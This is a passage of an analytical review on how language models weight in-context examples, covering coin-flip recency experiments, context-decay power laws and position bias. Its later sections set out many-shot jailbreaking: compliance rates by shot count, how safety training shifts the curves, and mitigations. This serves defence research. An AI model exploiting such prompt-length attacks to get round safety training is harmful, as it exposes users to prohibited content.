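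The experiments above mostly measured accuracy or attention, which provide little evidence about this curve. In the bursty sequences that Chan and colleagues used, one earlier example was enough to determine the label, so an ideal predictor trained on them would become almost certain after one example. The test always showed four examples of each character, so it couldn't measure whether the model did. Similarly, an induction head might give an earlier continuation the same attention whether it recurs 50% or 90% of the time in the text. The rest of the network would have to turn that attention into the right probability.

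A model's word repetition should partly match that of its training text, because training lowers the average negative log-probability of the text, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If a second "Kennedy" follows the first in about a quarter of news stories, a well-trained model should roughly reproduce that rate. But this argument applies only to contexts like those in the training text. A prompt with 500 questions, all answered in the same peculiar style, is unlike nearly all of them, so training does little to determine the curve at that length. Lee and colleagues trained models on prompts with up to 31 examples and found that transformers were among the designs that deteriorated most when prompts became much longer.

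Some of a model's tendency to repeat may also come from the way transformers learn. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that small transformers repeat themselves early in training on an arithmetic task. On another task, whose data had almost no repetition, the outputs didn't become noticeably more repetitive but became much less varied than the data, which the researchers count as another form of the same bias. This result is only weak evidence that repetition can arise without bursty data.

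A direct test would be to train identical transformers on artificial texts with the same overall word frequencies but different burstiness. Words in one text might follow a Pólya urn whose pseudo-counts total 2, and words in another an urn whose pseudo-counts total 20. For a word with a prior probability of 1%, ten occurrences in a row should raise its probability to 84% in the first text and 34% in the second. Other texts could vary the decay exponent β, for example from 0.2 to 0.8, to change how quickly a word's influence falls with distance.

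After training, every model would get the same prompts, with a word repeated from one to a thousand times and at various distances. If the models learn their curves from the text, the pseudo-counts and decay exponents fitted to their predictions should follow those of their training texts. If the transformer design determines the curves, models trained on different texts should behave alike. Some prompts would need much longer runs than the training texts had, because a match on familiar lengths might show only that training had worked. The experiment would also need to check that every model had learned to copy, since some combinations of frequency and reliability produce no induction heads.

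Researchers could try something similar with real text. To improve recall, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) copied passages averaging 64 tokens to later points in the same training sequence and varied how often it did so. Keeping the number of copies fixed and varying their distance from the original would show whether a model's sensitivity to distance follows the spacing of repetitions in its training text.

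## How heavily do transformers weight recent context?

A model that has learned to copy from its context might weight all earlier items equally or give older ones less weight. These possibilities are hard to distinguish using ordinary text, because nobody knows the right prediction for the next word. Coin flips make this easier, because we can calculate what a given learner should predict after any sequence of heads and tails.

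### A coin whose bias changes

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed language models sequences of 100 coin flips. The coin came up heads 75% of the time in the first 50 flips and 25% in the last 50. The researchers tracked the probability each model gave to heads as the sequence went on.

A Pólya urn weights all flips equally, so after the hundredth flip it would still predict heads about half the time. The models adjusted faster than that. To match them, Gupta and colleagues started with pseudo-counts a for heads and b for tails, and shrank both by a discount factor before adding each new flip:

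a ← γa + 1 and b ← γb after heads

a ← γa and b ← γb + 1 after tails

The predicted probability of heads is a/(a + b). This model is the discounted urn with a fading prior. Once the prior has faded, the prediction depends only on an exponentially decaying cache and equals the share of heads in it.

The total weight of the flips approaches 1/(1 − γ). This is the effective window, the number of fresh flips that would weigh as much as the whole history. Here are the fitted values of γ, with the windows they imply:

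| Model | Fitted γ | Effective window (flips) | Share of weight on the latest flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.3268 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4910 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.3087 | 1.4 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8807 | 8.4 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.4655 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 0.8781 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6903 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.9107 | 11.2 | 9% |

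These windows are so short that, with the value for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined. With windows this short, the hundredth shot of a many-shot prompt would also add little.

"Instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this training generally lowers γ, making models quicker to switch when the evidence changes. γ did fall in Gemma and Llama, but in Mistral it rose from 0.69 to 0.91, which more than tripled the model's window. With only three pairs of models and one exception among them, the evidence for a general rule is weak.

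The models also gave examples more weight than descriptions. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. When a prompt simply stated the coin's bias, the models without instruction training mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Three example flips improved predictions considerably, but even 100 flips of an unchanging coin left some error. Discounting would explain a lasting error, because estimates would keep depending mainly on the most recent flips. For a 75% coin, the standard deviation of the estimates stays at about 11 percentage points with γ at 0.88 and 26 points with γ at 0.4655, however many flips the model has seen.

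### Dice, shifting averages and attention

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, ran similar tests with a six-sided die whose most likely face changed after 50 rolls, and with random numbers whose average shifted from 2 to −2. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with and without instruction training. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and they report lower values after instruction training. But instruction training raised Mistral's γ on coin flips, so its effect may depend on the task.

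Their discount works slightly differently. Before each update, they raise the learner's whole probability distribution over possible dice to the power γ and rescale it. This flattens the distribution but leaves an already flat one unchanged, so a flat prior never fades. After a long run of sixes with γ = 0.9, the probability of another six would level off at 11/16 (about 69%), while the version for coin flips would approach certainty. Both studies call their parameter γ and find it below 1, but the two formulas give different predictions for a long run of identical shots, and a sequence that changes halfway does little to show which is right.

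The two papers also seem to disagree about attention. Gupta and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.02 and −0.03) between how much attention a model gave to a stretch of flips and how good its estimate was. Zhang and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B gave more attention to past rolls, its predictions were closer to those of the fitted filter, with a strong correlation of −0.85 between attention and the gap between the two sets of predictions. But Zhang and colleagues' introduction describes attention and the quality of inference as decoupled, which contradicts this result.

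The two results mostly do not conflict, because the teams correlated different things, and neither result shows that attention determines the discount. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with an urn model that never discounts past evidence, so a language model that discounts consistently would count as inaccurate however it used attention. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with the discounted filter that fitted it best. They also computed their correlation over the successive steps of a sequence. As rolls accumulate, there is more past evidence to attend to and the model's initial bias matters less, so attention and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other.

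### Is forgetting a mistake?

If a coin's bias can change, an ideal learner would give old flips less weight because they may not reflect the current bias. Discounting only adds noise when the bias is fixed, since every flip is then equally informative. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) applies the same kind of exponential discount to language models and, as its title suggests, treats it as useful.

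We calculate that the best discount factor γ for the coin experiment, which sets how fast the estimate forgets old flips, would have been about 0.89. This value minimizes the total squared error over 100 flips, ignoring the first few. The error has two sources. Noise adds 0.1875 × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) at every flip, where 0.1875 is the variance of a single flip. After the change, the estimate also lags behind the coin, which adds about 0.25/(1 − γ²) in total.

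For such a sequence, the γ values of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct all give close to the best constant rate of forgetting. The average squared error is about 0.02 at the best γ and 0.07 at Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's γ of 0.4655. A learner that never forgot would also get roughly 0.07.

The close matches are limited evidence because a model has no advance information that the coin will change exactly once. A better learner would also keep the old flips until a run of tails suggested that the coin had changed, then drop them, rather than forget at a constant rate. Fitting a single γ to this learner would give a value below 1, even though the learner would forget almost nothing while the coin stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues say that the undiscounted filter fails because it can't discount outdated evidence after the change. Both studies therefore measured forgetting on sequences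 where forgetting helps. Fitting γ to an unchanging coin would better test whether models forget when they shouldn't.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did use coins with a fixed chance of heads (25%, 50% or 75%), though they didn't fit a discount factor. They showed seven instruction-trained models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips one at a time over a conversation. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

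A strong prior that never fades would explain the smaller models' behavior. Discounting alone doesn't explain the larger models' behavior, because it makes individual predictions vary more but still leaves their average at 75% for a 75% coin once the prior has faded. A learner that chooses between two fixed hypotheses could overshoot. If it considered only a coin with 95% heads and one with 5%, it would soon become almost sure of the first and predict heads about 95% of the time. The larger models apparently do more than count outcomes, with or without forgetting.

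The format also affects predictions. When Samanta and colleagues put the same flips in a single prompt, the smallest models sometimes gave visibly different predictions, but the difference shrank as models got larger.

### Testing whether order matters

In an urn model, the order of the flips doesn't matter, a property called exchangeability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this property. A language model given 50 flips can predict the next flip immediately, or it can first generate another 20 flips and then predict the one after those. Averaged over many repetitions, the two predictions should be equal, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin.

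Most models passed when they generated half as many flips as they had seen, with GPT-4 the main exception. They failed more often when they generated twice as many. Some of these failures may have happened because the models lost track of the task. A model with a 1% chance of doing so at each flip has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 flips. But models also failed on shorter continuations of other tasks. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with random numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did with invented patient records that linked a symptom to a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, meaning that it doesn't follow the rules of probability for updating a belief.

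Passing this test is weaker evidence about recency than it seems. A discounted urn with a fading prior also passes, because its average prediction doesn't change as it generates more flips. A model could therefore pass even with the short windows that Gupta and colleagues found.

In another test, which is more useful here, they had each model continue the sequence many times and measured how much the share of heads varied between continuations. This spread reflects the model's uncertainty about the coin, and for an ideal learner it should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. It would not shrink this way for a discounted urn with γ at 0.69, because most of the urn's continuations would become nearly all heads or nearly all tails within about 25 flips, however many real flips came first.

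Falck and colleagues found that the spread shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but at close to the ideal rate for Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3. Gupta and colleagues fitted a γ of 0.69 for Mistral-7B. If it always discounted that heavily, its spread should hardly have shrunk at all. The simplest explanation is that much of the measured discount was a response to the change in the coin, although the prompts also differed between the two studies.

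### How far back context helps in natural text

Each flip in these prompts takes only a few tokens, so a window of eight flips covers a few dozen tokens at most. In ordinary text, models use context from much further back.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how preceding text affects Llama-3.1-8B's predictions in 449 documents from ten collections, ranging from English novels and news to Turkish talks and Finnish literature. He took a 30-token passage from the middle of each document and measured its perplexity as he increased the preceding text from one token to 1,024. To isolate the benefit of word order, he repeated the measurement with the preceding tokens shuffled and subtracted the improvement they gave from the improvement with the real text.

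The benefit of each added token of context fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the token's distance back in the text. The exponent averaged 1.04 and ranged from 0.75 to 1.31 across collections. With an exponent of exactly 1, tokens 10 to 100 places back contribute as much in total as those 100 to 1,000 places back, because the second group is ten times as large and each token in it contributes a tenth as much. A power law fitted better than an exponential curve in all ten collections, though only barely for spontaneous English speech. When measured in log-probability instead of perplexity, the benefit fell a little faster than 1/d, with an average exponent of 1.18.

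The value 1.04 does not estimate the decay exponent β of a cache, because the subtraction removes the effect that a cache of single words describes. Such a cache makes the same predictions from scrambled words as from readable text, so its order-specific benefit would be zero at every distance. The 1/d law describes the other information that context provides, such as phrases and the course of an argument.

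Barenholtz's control with random tokens shows why the subtraction was necessary. Before it, perplexity on these tokens also seemed to follow a power law, with slopes of −1.27 for Llama and −1.34 for Mistral, similar to those for real language, even though random tokens don't depend on earlier ones. After the subtraction, the effect was close to zero. A power law in raw perplexity is therefore weak evidence of long memory, and a decaying cache fitted to it might be capturing how the model adapts to an unfamiliar kind of text.

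A model trained on readable text may handle scrambled text badly, which is why Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) avoided complete scrambling in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. If scrambling harms the model's predictions beyond the effect of removing information, the subtraction overstates the value of word order.

Barenholtz also tried the gentler change of shuffling whole sentences, which made a difference mainly when they were within about 100 tokens of the passage. Further back, the content of the sentences mattered more than their order, and the benefit of keeping them intact declined more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.78. At long range, then, a transformer behaves somewhat like a cache of sentences, which would also ignore their order. The influence was spread widely across the context. Removing a single sentence made predictions worse about 90% of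 the time if it was within 32 tokens, and still 55% to 60% of the time beyond 500 tokens. Removing a sentence with no influence would presumably make them worse about half the time.

### Cutting the context short

Kim (2026), in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*, measured how much a model's next-token prediction changes when it can see only the last w tokens of a 1,024-token text. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next tokens, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, the change shrank as w^(−0.44) for books and w^(−0.38) for computer code, so doubling the window removed only about a quarter of the remaining difference.

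A power law again fitted much better than an exponential curve. A stretched exponential, the type of curve that describes the gaps between uses of a word, fitted slightly better than the power law within the measured range, so Kim claims only that the decline is slower than exponential.

We can compare this roughly with a cache whose weights fall as d^(−β), where d is the distance back in tokens. If β is above 1, the share of the total weight more than w tokens back shrinks as w^(−(β − 1)). If predictions change in proportion to the lost weight, Kim's results correspond to a β of about 1.4. That is steeper than Barenholtz's figure, but Kim's measure includes the influence of the words themselves and counts every change in the prediction, whether it helps or not.

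Lufkin and colleagues looked much further back, in books and scientific documents of up to 131,000 tokens. They measured code length, the average negative log-probability of the text in bits, using four models with up to 70 billion parameters. More context reduced the code length at every distance they measured, with no sign of a plateau. Each doubling of the context gave about 17% to 23% less improvement than the one before, an exponent of 0.27 to 0.38 for the gain per doubling. The exponent for the gain per added token, which is Barenholtz's measure, is higher by 1, or 1.27 to 1.38.

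They also cut the context into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all of them except the nearest. Shuffling reduced the benefit of long contexts, and smaller chunks reduced it more. Code and computer-checked mathematical proofs behaved differently from prose. For code, the gain per doubling stayed about level for the first thousand characters or so, and for proofs it peaked after a few hundred, so a single power law fitted neither.

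None of these measurements gives β directly, because adding older text also increases the amount of text. Extra context has diminishing returns even in an urn model that weights all observations equally, regardless of distance. After n observations, the urn's average excess negative log-probability is about 1/(2n), so doubling n reduces it by about 1/(4n). The gain per doubling therefore falls as a power of n with exponent 1, even though distance has no effect. Separating distance from amount would require moving the same example further back while keeping the prompt length fixed.

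The results rule out a fixed exponential discount with a window of a few dozen tokens as a description of how models use context in prose, since it would leave almost no influence at 1,000 tokens. The windows from the coin experiments seem to apply to coin flips, or perhaps to any short list of outcomes that might change, and not to transformers in general. Most of the long-range influence in prose improves predictions, so it doesn't count as overweighting.

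### The pull of the opening

Transformers often weight the beginning and end of a text more heavily than the middle. Researchers call these effects primacy and recency. A decaying cache can produce recency but not primacy, because the first token is always the furthest away and so gets the least weight.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the influence of both the earliest and the most recent tokens to the transformer's design. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens can influence every later one, and their influence builds up from layer to layer. Two other features favour recent tokens. Each layer adds its result to what a position already holds, which preserves the latest token's own information, and the usual ways of encoding position tend to favour nearby tokens. The theory's predictions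 closely matched measured influence in 30 combinations of models and texts.

The pattern may not require training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a 24-layer transformer with random weights, and removing the position encoding made almost no difference. In Chowdhury's formula, primacy grows with depth. In a simplified network consisting only of even attention to all earlier tokens, one layer gives every token the same influence on the last position. With two layers, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through the text is proportional to ln(1/x), so a token 1% of the way through has nearly seven times the influence of one in the middle. These figures measure how strongly a change in one token could affect the output, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that they measure how well a model retrieves information.

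Trained models given short passages weight the most recent words (recency) much more heavily than the earliest ones (primacy). Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each word in a ten-word window contributed to predicting the next one. In early layers, the last two words accounted for about 30% to 40% of the total, compared with 20% if all words had mattered equally. In the final layer, nearly all the importance was on the last word, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from that position. Primacy was small and weakened after the early layers. The pattern was almost the same when the researchers scrambled the words, so at least part of the recency effect doesn't depend on what the text says. Recency was somewhat stronger for words such as "the" and "of", and primacy for nouns and verbs.

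Changing the discount factor wouldn't make a cache favour both ends of a text. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits an exponential memory curve that can give older evidence either less weight or more, but a single exponential can only rise or fall with distance. The cache would need a separate component for the opening. That component would add little in Barenholtz's data. After he allowed for distance, the first sentences of the context had no extra influence in TED talks and only a little in English fiction, where opening sentences often introduce characters who appear again later.

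## How does the effect of examples grow with their number?

Anthropic's 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaks counted how often Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, gave harmful answers after different numbers of shots. The requests came from four categories that AI companies' usage policies prohibit:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
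| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The unrounded figures are all multiples of 1/256, so the first row probably represents at most three harmful answers in any category. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau, although the rate for discrimination barely rose at the end.

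When measured in percentages, the behaviour seems to appear suddenly somewhere after 16 shots, but its log-odds rise more steadily. For deception, the log-odds rose by an average of about 1.0 with each doubling of the number of shots between 16 and 205.

Other behaviours needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users in more than half its answers after about 8 shots, and in more than 90% after 256. On yes-or-no questionnaires about traits such as psychopathy, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all gave the malign answer nearly every time after more than about 128 shots. A separate group within the team, using its own code and a public set of 200 harmful requests, got harmful answers from Claude 2.0 31% of the time with 128 shots.

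### The power law

Percentages can't register a change while the model still refuses almost everything. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-probability that a model gave to particular harmful answers. Averaged over many questions, it followed

C n^(−α) + K

where n is the number of shots. C sets the height of the curve, the shot exponent α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor that it would approach with unlimited shots.

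This formula goes to infinity at zero shots, so an appendix replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is one more fitted number. This version stays finite and fits well at small n. Shots hardly change the prediction until their number approaches n_c, much as a few shots hardly change the predictions of an urn model with large pseudo-counts.

The study plots its fits but doesn't report the exponents, so the plots give only a rough idea of them. For the harmful requests, the scores range from roughly 400 to 560 as the shots increase from 1 to 64. If K is zero, a power law across that whole range would have an exponent of only about 0.08. For the questionnaires, the scale covers about four powers of ten, so the exponents must be much larger.

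Most of this difference probably comes from the length of the answers. The score adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. A yes-or-no answer is very short, while an answer to a harmful request can run to several paragraphs, and even a fully compliant model would be unlikely to produce exactly those paragraphs. The floor K should absorb this effect, but α and K are hard to separate. For example, 560n^(−0.08) and 180n^(−0.5) + 380 both fall from 560 to about 402 between 1 and 64 shots and differ by only about 7% at 8 shots, although the second exponent is about six times the first. Comparing shot exponents between tasks therefore means little unless the floors are known.

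The harmless tasks that also followed power laws were six sets of questions on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. The researchers gave these to the base model from which they had trained Claude 2.0. They took the match as some evidence that jailbreaks and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. This evidence is weak because many processes produce power laws. Barenholtz, for example, got one from random tokens. Power laws have since appeared well outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that in one experiment, each doubling of the number of examples reduced a video model's error by 5.9%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09.

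### Larger models

Anthropic found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. If that held in general, the problem would get worse as models grew.

The same paper also found that larger models do not always learn faster from their prompts. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a sum of two terms, one depending only on the number of shots and the other only on model size, best described the scores on two harmless tasks (school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions). Larger models started with lower scores and had a lower floor, but their scores fell by the same amount for the same number of shots. This formula did not fit the psychopathy questionnaire. Nobody has a rule for predicting whether a larger model will learn faster on a new task or only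 start with an advantage.

### Thousands of harmless examples

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, used many more examples, up to 8,192, on harmless tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They mostly measured task performance, which did not always improve with more examples.

Translation into languages with little training text kept improving up to 997 shots, which used all the available examples. On a standard 100-point scale, the score for Bemba rose from 28.3 with one shot to 43.3 with 250 and 47.2 with 997. The score for Kurdish rose from 39.5 to 42.7 and then 44.0. Improvement lasted longest on an artificial task in which the model reads 20 binary digits and states, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Accuracy on this task was still rising at 8,192 shots.

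Other tasks peaked early. News summaries got worse after 50 shots, and the model sometimes invented dates and times even though the example summaries contained none. Accuracy on competition mathematics and on graduate-level science questions peaked at about 125 shots. When the model itself had written the example solutions for mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 25 shots, some five percentage points higher, and didn't fall much afterwards.

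Two versions of the same model could also have quite different curves. On a planning task about moving packages by truck and plane, an early version improved only up to about 10 shots. A version released a couple of months later started at 42% and climbed steadily to 62%.

In the experiment closest to a jailbreak, Agarwal and colleagues rotated the sentiment labels in the examples, so that negative news was called "neutral", neutral news "positive" and positive news "negative". The model did badly with few shots, but with many its accuracy approached what it achieved with normal labels. So a long prompt can override a strong habit from training even where no safety training is involved. The model's confidence in its own answers first fell, then rose sharply and levelled off. In an urn model with two habits, using the normal labels and using the rotated ones, confidence would also fall at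 first, because the prediction has to pass through an even split between them.

Later work suggests that the limit depends on how a task uses the examples. *AdapShot* (2026) reviews studies in which gains continued longest on tasks with many possible labels. It also cites a comparison in which models handled 64,000 tokens of examples when similar examples were enough to answer a question, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens when they had to combine all the examples. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, describes a formula in which performance on three tasks levels off as the prompt gets longer, with a characteristic length for each task.

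### When the score and the behaviour disagree

Agarwal and colleagues found that the negative log-probability of the correct written solutions didn't get worse after 125 shots, although the model was solving fewer mathematics and science problems. Solutions written by people also gave better scores when used as examples than solutions written by the model, but the model's solutions often led to more correct answers. When the examples came from one set of mathematics problems and the test from another, the score hardly changed while accuracy kept rising.

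Their explanation is that a problem has many correct solutions, but the score covers only one. A model can get better at reproducing a particular textbook's style without getting better at mathematics, or the reverse.

The same applies to harmful answers, because a model can comply with a request in wording unlike the reference answer. A smooth power law in the score therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in harmful behaviour, and a small improvement in the score can accompany a large change in behaviour. The questionnaires largely avoid this problem because their answers are yes or no, so they are better data for testing a cache model.

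### Safety training raises the curve

If C and α describe the danger, safety training could help by raising C, the curve's starting height, or by lowering α, which would make the curve flatter. Anthropic tracked both during the two usual kinds of training: supervised learning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for them. Harmful answers became less likely at the start, so the curve began higher, but it fell just as steeply as before, and K didn't change noticeably.

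The researchers then trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful shots. Testing them with more shots gave the same result as before. As a side effect of the training, examples of good behaviour stopped making any difference, because the models had already learned to give harmless answers.

How much protection a higher starting score provides depends on the exponent. If K is zero, reaching a score L takes (C/L)^(1/α) shots. Doubling C then doubles that number when α is 1, quadruples it when α is 0.5, and multiplies it by about a thousand when α is 0.1. Anthropic accepts that this might be enough protection for a model with a limited context window. But a higher starting score only increases the number of shots needed, and context windows have grown quickly.

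### Height and slope in an urn

It is tempting to equate the height of the curve with the static model and its slope with the weight given to context. An urn does not work that way. In the worked example, with a = 0.1 pseudo-counts for the behaviour and b = 9.9 against it, safety training could multiply b by ten. Alternatively, it could make each shot count for only a tenth as much. The resulting probabilities are almost identical once there are a few shots:

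| Urn | No shots | 10 shots | 100 shots | 1,000 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Ten times the pseudo-counts against | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Each shot counts a tenth as much | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Both changes multiply the required number of shots by about ten, and neither changes the curve's eventual slope. We can tell them apart only from the first column. Safety training made harmful answers less likely even without any shots, so extra pseudo-counts against the behaviour are the simpler description of what Anthropic found.

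Flattening the slope would instead require older shots to lose influence, as with a larger decay exponent β and a fixed prior, or the context's total weight to be capped, as in a cache with a fixed λ. Ordinary safety training apparently had neither effect.

Anthropic's tests of changes to the prompt also allow a rough comparison with the urn. With 205 harmful shots, the language model complied with 61% of requests. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the shots reduced this to 54%. An urn that gives 61% after 205 shots has about 131 pseudo-counts against the behaviour, and adding 20 more would reduce the probability to 58%, fairly close to the measured 54%. But a short written warning before and after the prompt cut compliance to 2%, which would take nearly 10,000 refusals in the urn. The warning contains no examples, so an urn, which only counts examples, can't explain why it works so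 much better than the refusals.

### Training that flattened the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did change the slope by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. These mixed ordinary conversations with recoveries, in which the model responds properly after a run of bad answers. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study.

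They tested it on three sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless questions, where the bad behaviour was insulting the user. At the largest number of shots, usually 48, two other language models judged whether each reply was appropriate. The untuned model insulted the user or otherwise misbehaved in 96% to 97% of replies in the insult test, and its failure rate on the harmful requests was between 21% and 46%. After fine-tuning, the failure rate was at most 4% on every set.

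For insults, the slope of the logarithm of the score rose from −0.013 to 0.001 per doubling of the shots, which is practically flat. On two of the sets of harmful requests, the slope became slightly positive, at 0.010 and 0.002, so extra shots made the harmful answers a little less likely. On the third set, it was still negative, at −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would return on that set at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the longest prompt they could test.

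The untuned model insulted users in 42% of replies at 4 shots and in almost all replies at 48, but its slope for insults looks tiny given that change. Over that range, the score would have fallen by about a tenth at most. Because of this weakness in the score, which also appeared in the mathematics results, the judged replies are more convincing evidence that the fine-tuning worked.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to a wider variety of prompt formats in their training data. The number of shots may also matter, since Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48. Their model may have learned to resist prompts of familiar lengths, and a flat line up to 48 shots is little evidence of what would happen at 500.

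Tuning did little harm to ordinary in-context learning. On an odd-or-even task similar to the one in the Gemini experiments, with up to 64 examples, the tuned and untuned models did equally well. Their scores on a standard test of conversation were 7.73 and 7.85 out of 10, which is not a significant difference, and the tuned model was less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In long, friendly conversations, however, judges who compared replies side by side preferred the untuned model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the tuned model's in 18% to 23%. Judged separately, both models' replies were equally acceptable.

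A cache with a single weight for all context could not do this. Lowering the weight enough to block the effect of the harmful examples would also have hurt performance on the odd-or-even task, which the model could learn only from its prompt. How closely the fine-tuned model follows its examples seems to depend on what they contain, which is closer to the context-dependent weight that Grave and colleagues suggested for their neural cache.

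### Evidence from 2026

Curves for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Most of the newer evidence concerns older open models or measures something other than the number of shots, and developers' reports don't always match outside tests. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a mitigation that neutralised many-shot jailbreaks even with 256 shots. But Ackerman and Panickssery found a small model from the same family easy to steer with 48 shots. Meta's training may have worked better for larger models or for the kinds of harm that its own tests covered.

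*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurements, with up to 256 shots. Its main models are versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. Harmfulness still rose with the number of shots in the unmodified models. It stayed flat in a Qwen model after the researchers zeroed a tiny fraction of its weights (0.0005% to 0.001% in their main experiments), chosen because they supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks.

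The modified models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. They followed instructions somewhat less well and refused too often, even turning down some harmless questions about money. Further training on harmful answers largely restored the old behaviour. In cache terms, the modification seems to have left the memory of the examples intact but damaged the model's ability to act on it. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that a model gives its context less weight.

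The evidence for a newer commercial model concerns a related effect, in which a few kinds of bad example make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that examples raised the rate of such behaviour by 30 to 32 percentage points in one susceptible Gemini model. The size of the effect depended on the model and on whether the harmful answers appeared as examples to continue or as some other kind of material, even when their content was identical. A plain cache model would predict the same effect in both cases because the words are the same.

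*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) calls the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking unexplained and proposes countering it with one fixed example of safe behaviour, without any training. In a plain urn model, one counterexample among hundreds of shots would make almost no difference. If a single example can reverse the effect of a long prompt, either recent examples count for far more than old ones or the model is using information in the example that a count omits.

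## Which model best predicts the many-shot curves?

In percentages, the rival learning curves look alike, since nearly all of them start low, rise and flatten. Their log-odds look quite different. Suppose that every predictor starts by giving the behaviour a probability of 1%, a log-odds of −4.6, and reaches 50%, a log-odds of zero, after about 10 shots. The log-odds are then:

| Predictor | 1 shot | 10 shots | 100 shots | 1,000 shots |
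|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache with γ = 0.9, fixed prior | −1.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pólya urn | −2.2 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Evidence that grows as N^0.3 | −2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| Cache with γ = 0.934, fading prior | −2.5 | 0 | 6.8 | 68 |
| Ideal choice between two hypotheses | −4.1 | 0 | 41 | 455 |

The cache with a fixed prior soon levels off. The urn's log-odds rise with the logarithm of N, the number of shots, while the ideal learner's rise linearly with N. The middle row shows the kind of curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, with an exponent chosen here for illustration. At 100 shots, this curve gives a probability of 0.990, compared with 0.91 for the urn.

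Two groups have fitted curves of this kind to real language models, but neither included an urn model, so comparing the urn model requires combining their results with the classical formulas.

### An ideal learner with a ceiling

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a version of the ideal learner. It is a latent-concept model, an account in which a language model infers from its prompt which hidden task or persona produced it. Take a questionnaire that could come from either a persona or the usual assistant. Let ρ be the prior probability of the persona, p₁ the probability that the persona would give the kind of answer shown, and p₀ the probability that the assistant would. After N shots, the odds in favour of the persona are

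ρ/(1 − ρ) × (p₁/p₀)^(sN)

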